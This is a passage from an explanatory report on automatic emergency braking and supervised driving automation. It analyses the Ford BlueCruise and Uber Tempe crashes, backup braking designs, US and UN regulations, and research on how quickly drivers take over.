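The Mach-E also has AEB, which is separate from the cruise control and has no such speed limit for responding to vehicles. It brakes only when the radar and camera together give the software high confidence in a hazard. Ford's forward collision warning requires less confidence, which fits the decision rule because a false chime does less harm than a false emergency stop. Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of radar-camera AEB to brake for a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark.

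A driver using BlueCruise at 70 mph at night therefore had to avoid a stopped car herself. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system and that detection of unlit vehicles at night is limited, but it does not mention that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

#### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone on Interstate 10 hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. He was probably more than three times over the legal alcohol limit, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

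The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. A driver ahead of him had seen it and changed lanes in time.

The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car's driver monitoring system, a camera that tracks where the driver is looking, warned him twice to watch the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last 5 seconds he looked mostly at the screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. The recorded glances at the road add up to 0.4 seconds at most, although the NTSB's analysis elsewhere puts the total at about a second. The system gave no further warning because it reacted only when he looked away continuously for 5 seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

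#### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 when it hit a Hyundai Elantra stopped in the left lane and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. According to police, the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died.

The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit. She had also used cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. The monitoring camera recorded her eyes as facing forward for the last 5 seconds, but its one photograph, taken 2 seconds before the impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. The system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone in the same direction.

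#### Whether the cars could have braked

In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact. Both drivers had left AEB on, but the software never sent a command for emergency braking.

In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors seem to have failed before any policy on false alarms could affect the outcome. The car kept data for only the last 2 seconds. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the software was tracking a moving car, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. It registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and its confidence in the threat was too low to trigger braking. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

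Full braking from the moment the software registered the Elantra would have reduced the impact speed by only about 7 mph. However, the car recorded only the object that the software had selected as the vehicle ahead, so the data cannot show whether the radar had detected the Elantra earlier and the software had filtered it out as a fixed structure.

The San Antonio crash is more troubling for Ford's policy because the Honda was stopped in plain view on a straight road. At nearly 75 mph, the cruise control would not have slowed for a stopped car that the sensors had never detected moving, even if they had identified it with confidence. It is unknown whether the sensors identified the Honda. The module that should have recorded this saved no data about the crash, possibly because it lost power.

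The benefit of braking at such speeds can be very large, even when the car cannot stop in time. The NTSB calculated what happens when a car 146 feet from a stationary vehicle starts braking at 1 g. From 62 mph, the car just stops in time. From 74 mph, it hits the vehicle at about 39 mph, but braking reduces the probability of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%. In the decision rule, B is greatest at the speeds where Ford's software was least likely to brake. A high false-alarm rate is therefore not a sufficient reason to ignore stationary vehicles, though Ford's threshold may still have been right, because p is lower at long range and a false stop is more dangerous on a highway.

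#### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who relied too much on the automation and stopped paying attention, and the Philadelphia crash also to alcohol. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run far above the speed limit.

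Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of the design, because a car that does not respond to a stopped vehicle at 75 mph has not malfunctioned if its maker programmed it that way.

The agency recommended that Ford require AEB to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. The software in the crashed cars let drivers use BlueCruise with AEB off. Ford says that versions 1.4 and later already require AEB, according to the news site ArcaMax. The requirement closes a gap, but it would not have affected either crash because AEB was on in both.

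NHTSA, which unlike the NTSB can order a recall, has been running its own investigation. In its engineering analysis, it counted 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents across the BlueCruise cars under investigation and comparable Ford models. Because the totals include the comparison models, they do not measure how often BlueCruise fails to brake for stationary vehicles. According to ArcaMax, the investigation was still under way after the NTSB announced its findings on 31 March 2026.

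A federal standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024 will leave carmakers less freedom to set the threshold. Most new light vehicles must comply by September 2029. According to the NTSB, the standard will require AEB to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at any speed up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, AEB will have to brake, but the standard does not specify by how much it must reduce the impact speed. A carmaker worried about false alarms could therefore still have AEB brake very late at 75 mph and comply.

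The standard is still far more demanding than the tests the 2022 Mach-E faced. US programmes then tested AEB against a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and the European programme at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all of them. These tests gave carmakers little reason to accept more false alarms in exchange for better braking at highway speed.

### Uber's experience without the hold

The most direct evidence against the one-second hold is Uber's report to the NTSB that hard braking for false alarms did not increase without it. If that is right, the second spent checking was no longer preventing many false stops, so it delayed braking with no benefit to justify the delay.

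The result applies to the software Uber used by then, which tracked and classified objects better than the version in the Tempe car. Without the hold, the old software might well have braked for many false alarms. If so, developers should improve perception until they no longer need to suppress braking, and until then keep the car off roads where a missed emergency could kill someone.

The tests are also limited by their low speed, 25 mph at most. Under Uber's new braking limits, a car needs about seven times as much room to stop from 70 mph as from 25 mph. An object seven times as far away takes up about a fiftieth of the area in a camera image, so the software has to decide whether to brake from much less evidence. Ford and NHTSA both identify long range as a source of false detections. A low false-alarm rate at 25 mph is therefore weak evidence of a low rate at the 45 mph of the Tempe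 tests, and even weaker evidence of one at highway speeds.

Rare false stops also take many miles to measure. If a car covers *n* miles without one, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in *n* miles. A car would need to drive about 3,000 miles without a false alarm to rule out the invented example's rate of one every 1,000 miles. On Uber's one-mile loop, that means 3,000 laps past the same signs, buildings and junctions. Software that makes no false stops there may still brake for an unfamiliar overpass.

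A developer can collect better evidence without causing any false stops. While a person drives, the software can run in the background and record each time it would have braked hard. Engineers can then check the recordings to see which hazards were real, at every speed and on every kind of road where they plan to let the software brake.

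## Why the carmaker's emergency braking was switched off, and how it can be kept

A developer that does not yet trust its own software to brake hard can leave the carmaker's AEB running as a backup. Uber's 2017 Volvo XC90s came with such a system, City Safety, as standard, but it never ran while Uber's ADS was driving. The problems with running both were technical, and Uber had solved them by the time it returned to public roads nine months after the crash.

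### Two systems in one car

A safety driver engaged Uber's ADS by pulling up a red knob on the centre console and pressing a button behind it. According to the NTSB, Volvo had given Uber access to its driver-assistance functions so that engaging the ADS also turned them off. Safety drivers therefore made no separate decision about AEB. On the night of the crash, the ADS disengaged about 19 minutes before the impact, and the safety driver drove for about ten seconds before engaging it again. Under this design, City Safety was last able to act during those ten seconds.

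Airbags and seat-belt pretensioners stayed on in both modes. Uber told investigators that every system required by federal safety standards also stayed on, but in 2018 no federal standard required automatic emergency braking.

Volvo and Uber gave radar interference as one reason for switching off City Safety, Volvo's emergency braking system. Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing their reflections. The eight radars Uber had mounted around the car, two of them facing forward, used the same frequencies as Volvo's. One radar could therefore pick up a signal from another and mistake it for its own echo. Such a signal can make a radar detect an object that isn't there or miss the weak echo of a real one. The companies considered such misreadings highly likely. Leaving City Safety on might also have made Uber's detection worse.

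They also lacked a rule for brake arbitration, which determines what the brakes do when two systems issue commands at once. For example, the ADS might request a deceleration of 1 m/s² to slow for a turn while AEB requests 9 m/s² because it has detected a pedestrian. Volvo had not designed the car's brake module to give either command priority.

Obeying the stronger braking command would have been right in Tempe, but it isn't always safe, because the car would then stop for false alarms from either system. Uber had reason to care about false stops. Its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those test cars had braked suddenly.

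Hard braking also uses tyre grip that the car may need for steering. If the tyres can produce a total acceleration *a* and the car is braking at *b*, the most they can still produce sideways is:

√(a² − b²)

On a road like Mill Avenue, where *a* is about 9 m/s², braking at 7 m/s² leaves about 5.7 m/s² for steering, while braking at 8.5 m/s² leaves only 3 m/s². An emergency stop by AEB could therefore prevent a swerve that would have worked.

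Always giving the ADS priority has the opposite flaw. In Tempe, 1.5 seconds before the impact, Uber's software had a plan to steer around Elaine Herzberg, and the plan was wrong. A backup that the ADS can always override is useless when the ADS has the wrong plan. A good rule must account for what each system has detected, whether there is room to steer, and how long the car can wait before acting.

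Because of these difficulties, Uber could not simply leave City Safety on, and the NTSB accepted that Uber had switched it off in response to technical complexities. But the difficulties do not explain why Uber kept testing on public roads at up to 45 mph without an equivalent system.

### What City Safety might have done in Tempe

Volvo simulated the crash for investigators as if City Safety had been on. Its engineers used video from the car's forward-facing cameras to create 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. For each variation, the simulation calculated when City Safety would have detected her on a collision path, warned the driver and braked.

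In the simulation, the collision warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and AEB began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

City Safety's warning would have come 2.3 seconds before the alert from Uber's ADS, and its braking would have begun 0.2 seconds before the ADS recognised an emergency. The braking lead is small, but City Safety would have kept braking while Uber's software delayed its own response.

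The car could have avoided the collision without stopping if it had slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 26 metres from the point of impact 1.4 seconds before the collision, travelling at 43.6 mph. If it had then braked at a steady 7 m/s², it would have reached that point about 0.9 seconds later than it did, at about 8 mph. In that extra time, Herzberg would have walked another 1.2 metres at an ordinary pace. This rough calculation fits Volvo's results well, because small differences in her walking speed or angle would decide whether the car missed her or hit her at low speed.

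#### Ideal sensors and a steady walk

Volvo's model assumed that the sensors worked ideally. It treated the pedestrian as detected on a collision path once she was fully within radar range and the camera's field of view, at 50 metres. At the car's recorded speed, that was about 2.6 seconds before impact and only a tenth of a second before the simulated warning, so the model allowed almost no time for identifying her. Uber's software, which used more sensors, tracked her for over four seconds and never classified her as a pedestrian.

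Darkness makes this assumption more doubtful. In preliminary government tests in late 2026, AEB in 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. A 2017 Volvo would probably have been less reliable at night than its simulated version. But streetlights lit Herzberg's path, so Mill Avenue was far from the hardest case.

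The simulated pedestrian also walked in a straight line at a constant speed. A real pedestrian may hurry, stop or turn back when she notices a car. Herzberg looked over her shoulder towards the car about a second before it hit her, when the simulated car would already have been braking. If she had then stopped in its lane, she would not have walked the extra distance that saved her in most of the variations, though the car's low speed would still have protected her.

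City Safety prevented the crash in 17 of the 20 variations Volvo tested, which shows that the system could have avoided the collision if it had detected the pedestrian promptly, and that its success did not depend on one exact walking speed. This does not mean it had an 85% chance of preventing the crash, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possible movements, and nothing shows that they were equally likely. Volvo was also testing its own product.

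#### A system near its limits

City Safety's pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph. When the simulated warning sounded, the real car was travelling at 44.6 mph. It dropped below 43 mph only about 1.1 seconds before impact, and only because it was slowing for a right turn. If the limit is applied strictly, AEB would have been unavailable for the first 0.3 seconds of its simulated braking.

The published limit may be a rounded conversion of 70 km/h, which is 43.5 mph. In that case, the car dropped below the limit almost exactly when the simulation had it start braking. But if Uber had planned for the car to continue straight at 45 mph, it would have stayed above the limit. So City Safety was an incomplete backup for Uber's tests, even without the radar and arbitration problems.

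Another published limit is harder to reconcile with the simulation. City Safety could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a bicyclist. Slowing by 28 mph from 43.6 mph would leave the car at almost 16 mph, but even the worst simulated impacts were below 10 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference. The published figures may understate how much the system could slow the car, or the simulation may overstate it. The difference would have had little effect on Herzberg's chance of survival, because the injury curve used earlier puts the risk of death below 1% at either speed.

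#### Track tests

Physical tests support the simulation, though none fully reproduces the crash. Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, set up the Tempe scenario on a closed course, with a standard 2017 XC90 travelling at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. This is the best evidence that real sensors could recognise a person with a bicycle, a combination that had confused Uber's software. But a dummy on a track is easier to detect than a pedestrian on a city street, because it moves predictably and has little around it to mislead the sensors.

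Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, last tested the XC90 before it introduced pedestrian AEB tests. The NTSB therefore looked at Euro NCAP's results for a 2017 Volvo S90, a saloon with the same generation of driver-assistance technology. The S90 avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs over a third more room to stop from 43.6 mph than from 37 mph. Euro NCAP did not add night-time pedestrian tests until 2018.

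The simulation, the Thatcham test and the S90 result all suggest that City Safety would have braked for Herzberg and made any impact much slower. They are weaker evidence that it would have prevented the collision. The NTSB likewise concluded only that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated the Tempe crash".

### How Uber and Volvo made the systems compatible

Uber changed the frequency of its own radars so that they no longer interfered with Volvo's. Uber's radars still worked effectively at the new frequency.

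Uber and Volvo also agreed on how to prioritize the two systems when both issue braking commands. The NTSB reports only that the choice depends on the circumstances, so outsiders cannot judge how well the rule handles a case like Tempe, where the ADS wrongly predicted that it could steer clear.

With both problems solved, Volvo's FCW and AEB could stay on while the ADS was driving. The NTSB concluded that this restored a layer of protection. Uber's new tests had a limit of 25 mph, well within City Safety's speed range for pedestrians. City Safety could also prevent collisions with other vehicles at speed differences of up to 31 mph, so it could prevent a crash into a stopped car on Uber's new route. At the old limit of 45 mph, it could only have made such a collision less severe.

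A developer that relies on a factory system can apply the same check before choosing a route. If that system stops working for pedestrians at 43 mph, a test at 45 mph has no automatic backup for them, even if the dashboard shows that the system is on.

Uber needed no new invention to keep Volvo's emergency braking on, which makes the original decision to switch it off harder to excuse. But it did need Volvo's cooperation to change how the brakes handled commands, and a small developer working on a car bought from a dealer may not get that. The change took at most the nine months between the crash and the new tests, and may have taken less, since many other changes were made in that time.

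### Backups inside and outside the driving system

A backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the main system. In a hypothetical example, an ADS misses 1 in 100 emergencies and a separate AEB system misses 1 in 5. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 1 in 500. If darkness or an unusual object often defeats both, so that AEB misses half of the emergencies the ADS misses, together they miss 1 in 200, which is still half as many as the ADS would miss alone.

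Volvo's City Safety had its own sensors and software. Uber's software failed to detect that Herzberg was crossing the road largely because of how it handled changes in an object's classification, and there is no reason to expect City Safety to share that fault.

Other developers build an independent layer into the ADS. Waymo's safety report of February 2021 describes separate collision avoidance systems that monitor the road immediately ahead of and behind the car, and slow or stop the car if the primary system fails to detect or respond to an object. The advantage over factory AEB is that the developer can design the layer for every speed and road the car will use, and can write the arbitration rule without asking another company. But the developer has to prove that the layer works, whereas a carmaker's AEB has usually been through independent tests and years of ordinary driving. If the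 layer uses the same sensors as the main software, a dirty lens or a failed unit can disable both.

This kind of layer can be much simpler than the software it protects. The main software has to predict where a pedestrian will go, while the backup may only need to detect that something solid is in the car's path and getting closer, however it is classified. Uber's ADS did not prioritize physical obstacles in this way.

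A developer can also remove the factory AEB and rely on the ADS for all emergency braking. This avoids conflicts between the two systems and may be sensible for a mature ADS whose sensors cover far more than a production car's radar and camera. Uber did this with an immature ADS that was not allowed to brake fully.

| Design | Example | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory AEB stays on under the ADS | Uber from December 2018 | Separate sensors and software, already tested in production cars | Covers only the carmaker's speeds and hazards; needs an arbitration rule |
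| Independent layer within the ADS | Waymo | The developer can match it to every route and speed | The developer has to prove it works; it may share sensors with the main software |
| ADS replaces AEB | Uber before the crash | No conflicting commands | A single error can leave the car without emergency braking |

For a prototype with a safety driver, keeping the factory AEB is usually the better starting point. The developer expects its own driving software to make mistakes, and the factory system can catch some of them. An internal layer becomes more important as tests move to speeds and situations that the factory system cannot handle. A developer can use both if it decides in advance whether the driving software, the factory AEB or the internal layer has priority over the brakes.

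### Add-on software that disables AEB

Owners can recreate Uber's problem in their own cars. Comma.ai sells a device that runs openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system that steers many ordinary cars and, in some, also controls speed.

In many models, openpilot leaves speed control to the car's own adaptive cruise control, and factory AEB remains available. AEB can be lost when openpilot takes over the accelerator and brakes. In some Toyotas, disconnecting the Driver Support Unit lets openpilot replace the factory cruise control, but comma.ai's documentation has warned that this disables AEB. In other cars, openpilot has offered its own speed control as an experimental option, with a similar warning.

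These cars lose automatic emergency braking (AEB) because the same factory unit often sends both cruise-control and emergency-braking commands. Blocking the unit's commands prevents two systems from sending conflicting speed commands, but it also disables AEB. Uber and Volvo avoided conflicts between systems in much the same way in 2018.

Openpilot does not fully replace the carmaker's emergency braking. Its published code limits its braking to about 3.5 m/s², half of Uber's cap in Tempe and well under half of what tyres can achieve on a dry road. A gentle limit makes sense for cruise control, because the driver can easily correct a mistake, but it is a poor substitute for an emergency stop. If a car had braked at that rate from the moment City Safety braked in Volvo's simulation, it would have hit Herzberg at about 31 mph.

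Although owners get a warning and a choice, and many older cars never had AEB, the pedestrians and other drivers who also benefit from it have no say. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that NHTSA scheduled a workshop for 10 December 2026 on how aftermarket modifications affect driver assistance. The agency wanted to balance owners' freedom to alter their cars against the need to keep safety-critical functions working.

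### When the driver presses the accelerator

Drivers can also override AEB while it is on. According to Tesla's owner's manuals, AEB may not brake, or may stop braking, if the driver accelerates hard or turns the wheel sharply. Many carmakers allow similar overrides. A firm push on the accelerator suggests that the driver has seen the hazard and wants to get out of its way, and braking could leave her stranded in front of a lorry.

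Pressing the accelerator is weaker evidence of attention when the car is steering itself. A driver may press it because the cruise control is too slow and then look away, or may press it while reaching for something on the floor. In the 2019 Florida crash that led to *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver had his foot on the accelerator while Autopilot was steering.

Partial automation thus requires a way to resolve conflicts between the driver and the car, as well as between two computers. The car has to detect whether the driver moved a pedal deliberately. A driver monitoring system could help by letting the accelerator cancel AEB only when the driver is looking at the road, although a driver can face forward without noticing the hazard. Carmakers could also require a harder or longer press to override AEB, but this could delay a driver who needs to accelerate out of danger.

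### What the rules allow

The federal AEB standard of May 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, forbids a manual control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, but allows automatic deactivation in certain situations. Carmakers asked for a manual switch and for changes to the provision on automatic deactivation. NHTSA refused both requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), saying the rule already addressed the carmakers' concerns.

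SEMA News, published by the trade association for aftermarket car parts, summarises the rule more strictly, saying it bans deactivation except in very limited law-enforcement cases. That summary fits the ban on switches better than the whole rule, because it leaves out automatic deactivation.

Under the standard, a carmaker could no longer let drivers switch AEB off and keep using hands-free driving, as Ford once did. Uber's arrangement is a harder case because the button that disabled City Safety also engaged the ADS, so turning off AEB was not its only purpose. Whether a new car could lawfully work this way would depend on when the standard permits automatic deactivation. If a car's AEB adjusts itself so that it no longer meets the standard, the car must warn the driver with a light.

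FMVSS 127 would also narrow the speed gap that limited City Safety. It requires AEB for pedestrians to operate at any speed between about 6 and 45 mph, which covers every speed the Uber car reached as it approached Herzberg. Cars must avoid pedestrians in track tests in daylight and darkness. They must also pass two tests for false activation, so a carmaker cannot meet the standard by making the system brake at everything.

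According to SEMA News, NHTSA concluded that companies that alter new cars and businesses that repair them must also avoid making a car noncompliant with the standard. A garage that disables AEB to install other software could therefore break the law. The federal ban on disabling required safety equipment does not apply to owners who modify their own cars, so it does not cover most home installations of openpilot.

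In late 2026, the standard's main deadline was still 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to September 2031 and September 2032. The agency said in its headline that it "extends" the mandate, but the change was only a proposal, open for public comment for 60 days after publication.

Carmakers have also challenged the standard in court, through a case that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main US trade group, filed in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the Department of Transportation reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

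NHTSA's view of the technology has changed. In 2024 it rejected the industry's claim that the requirements were impracticable, citing a test in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 43.5 mph in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. In 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Both statements can be true, because avoiding a stationary car at 43.5 mph is easier than avoiding one at 62 mph or a pedestrian in the dark. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency also warned in its notice that carmakers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles.

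Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found the government's hurry to put automated vehicles on the road especially puzzling, since they also depend on automatic braking. In its request for comments, NHTSA showed the opposite worry by asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, the concerns that led Uber and Ford to hold their systems back.

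UN Regulation 152, in force since January 2020, sets international rules for AEB in cars and vans. The European Union applies it, and since July 2026 EU law has required all new cars to have AEB that responds to pedestrians and cyclists. The US does not use the regulation.

Regulation 152 is more permissive about switches than FMVSS 127. A carmaker may let the driver turn AEB off if this takes at least two deliberate actions, a warning light stays on, and the system turns back on the next time she starts the car. AEB may also turn off automatically in situations such as towing or off-road driving. A driver may interrupt emergency braking with an action that shows she is aware of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor.

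European rules let a driver who is tired of false alarms switch off emergency braking, but require her to do so again on every trip. American rules keep the braking on, but a badly tuned system may then annoy or endanger a driver who cannot disable it. Under either set of rules, there is less reason to allow a switch in a supervised automated vehicle, because the driver is more likely to need help when she has stopped watching the road.

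## Whether a watching supervisor can step in in time

A supervisor who never takes her eyes off the road can still fail if the danger becomes clear too late. Whether she has enough time depends on speeds, distances and human reactions. This discussion assumes for now that she is looking ahead, because how well people keep watching is a separate question.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between a hazard becoming visible and the last moment at which braking still avoids the collision. A car travelling at speed *v* that can brake at deceleration *a* needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds. The budget is therefore:

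time budget = time to impact − v/(2a)

Here the time to impact is how long the car would take to reach the hazard without slowing. The car takes v/a seconds to stop, twice as long as the term in the formula, because its average speed while braking is half of v. Subtracting the full stopping time would make the budget too short.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver in the Tempe crash could have stopped the car in time by starting to brake fully within 3.5 seconds of the ADS first detecting Elaine Herzberg, or within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving a curve. It also reported that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and it appears to have subtracted that from the time left before impact. The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which gives exactly 3.5 seconds. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, which gives 1.8 seconds, close to the agency's 1.9.

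Estimates of the time available to react are longer when calculated from distances. The estimates here are simple calculations from the NTSB's data, not the agency's own results. At 44 mph and 0.92 g, the car needs about 70 feet to stop. It was 350 feet away at the first detection, which left 280 feet, or about 4.3 seconds, before braking had to begin. At the end of the curve, 243 feet away, about 2.7 seconds remained. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and these longer estimates strengthen that conclusion.

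The shorter of these two times is the fairer one to judge an ordinary driver by. When the sensors first detected Herzberg, the car was coming out of a curve beneath an overpass, and drivers in a curve don't usually scan beyond their own lane. Once the road straightened, she was within the area that an attentive driver normally scans.

A driver would have had much less time, about 0.9 seconds, if Herzberg had become visible only when she appears in the car's own videos, about 2 seconds before impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at night could see considerably better than the footage suggests. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The officer was looking for a pedestrian and had plenty of time to find one, so a driver at 45 mph would probably have noticed Herzberg from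 a shorter distance.

| Event in Tempe | Seconds before impact | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| ADS first detects Herzberg | 5.6 | 4.3 s |
| Car leaves the curve | 3.9 | 2.7 s |
| Volvo's collision warning, in simulation | 2.5 | 1.4 s |
| ADS recognises an emergency | 1.2 | 0.1 s |
| Safety driver looks up | About 1 | None |
| ADS sounds its alert | 0.2 | None |

Even if Uber's software had alerted the safety driver at the start of its one-second hold, she would have had only a tenth of a second to begin full braking, less time than anyone needs to react. The software would have had to detect the danger much earlier for an alert to let her stop the car.

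Being slightly late is costly. If a driver starts braking *t* seconds after the budget runs out, the car hits a stationary hazard at a speed of:

√(2avt)

At 44 mph on Mill Avenue, a car that brakes a tenth of a second too late to stop hits the hazard at about 13 mph, and one that brakes half a second too late hits it at about 30 mph. If the delay is a little over a second, the car reaches the hazard before braking has slowed it at all.

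The 2.7-second figure also assumes that the driver brakes as hard as the road allows, at 9 m/s². At 5 m/s², it would shrink to 1.8 seconds. But slowing down or steering, without stopping, might be enough to miss a pedestrian.

Supervising drivers can have far more time to step in than the one in Tempe had. Lack of time cannot explain why the Ford driver in the San Antonio crash failed to brake. He had a clear view of the stopped Honda for about 12 seconds. Even at nearly 75 mph, he could have waited about 10 seconds before braking hard and still stopped in time, if his tyres gripped as well as the Volvo's did in Tempe.

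### How long people take to respond

Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from an alert or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

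The average response time of 2.72 seconds is close to the 2.7 seconds available in Tempe, but it includes many experiments that gave people plenty of time. People used that time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before taking over. Within studies that compared longer and shorter time limits, people took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to respond when they had more time. The average response time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 2.14 seconds in studies of Level 2 automation.

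The statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to these data can estimate response times for conditions closer to those in Tempe. For a driver supervising Level 2 automation in an urgent situation, with no alert, no other task and no surrounding traffic to consider, the model's coefficients imply an average response time of about 1.8 seconds. A driver who responded in that time would have begun braking with about 0.9 of the 2.7 seconds available in Tempe remaining.

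In the same model, a driver who responds to a sound takes about 1.5 seconds to react, slightly longer than the 1.4 seconds Volvo's simulated warning would have left. A driver who noticed Herzberg only because of the warning would therefore, on average, have braked just too late to stop before hitting her, though probably early enough to avoid a fatal impact.

Average response times hide the slow responses that cause crashes. Suppose a group of drivers averages 1.8 seconds, with an invented standard deviation of 0.8 seconds and the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times. About one driver in eight would take longer than 2.7 seconds. The published averages also leave out participants who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they are.

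Several features of the experiments limit what they can show about safety drivers:

- Almost all of the studies used driving simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. Only five used real cars.
- Participants took over about a second faster the second time than the first. A safety driver may go months without a real emergency, so the slower, first response is probably the better guide to hers.
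- The analysis covered only people with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. Uber told its safety drivers to hover over both, which should save some movement time if they keep it up.
- Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, enough to use up the margin in Tempe.

Industry records show similar variation in takeover times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Some of that spread may arise because the companies start and stop timing at different points.

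About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the ADS alerted the safety driver that it was disengaging, and she took manual control 3 seconds later. In the crash itself, she started to steer about a second after she looked up. Her faster response to visible danger fits the finding that people take longer to respond when they have more time, but by then it was too late to stop.

### What happens after the driver takes over

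Takeover time ends when the driver first acts, but the car may still be getting closer to the hazard. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied this on real roads, collecting 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars carried recording equipment based on openpilot. About two-thirds of the recordings came from cars using the manufacturer's own driver assistance. After removing planned manoeuvres such as turns and stops at red lights, they analysed 6,206 takeovers.

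In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. The researchers tracked time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch to manual control than in the five seconds before it. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

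These figures do not show that most drivers reacted too late. If a car is closing at speed *c* on a vehicle that is a distance *s* ahead and moving at a steady speed, constant braking at c²/(2s) is just enough to avoid a collision. But Wang and Zhou show that the time to collision starts to rise only when braking exceeds c²/s, twice that rate. With a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a driver who brakes steadily at 3 m/s² will avoid the collision comfortably, even though her time to collision keeps falling at first.

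The results show that a supervisor's first touch of the brake pedal is a poor measure of success. In takeovers where the car had been closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and 17% of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². Most of these drivers may not have needed to brake harder. But a time budget that assumes braking at 9 m/s² overstates the time available to a driver who brakes moderately at first while judging how serious the danger is.

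### Why silent failures are harder

When a car alerts the driver to take over, she learns that she must act and roughly when. In a silent failure, the car gives no sign of a problem, so she has to notice the hazard and also conclude that the car will not respond to it.

When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, drivers took over an average of 0.58 seconds faster with an alert. Across different studies, however, the average takeover time was longer with an alert (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), probably because researchers mostly used alerts in tests of more advanced automation, where drivers also had longer to respond. Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving at SAE levels 2 and 3 to manual control*, covered 51 studies and estimated that alerts reduce takeover time by about 65%. Both meta-analyses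 found that alerts help, but their estimates of the effect differ widely.

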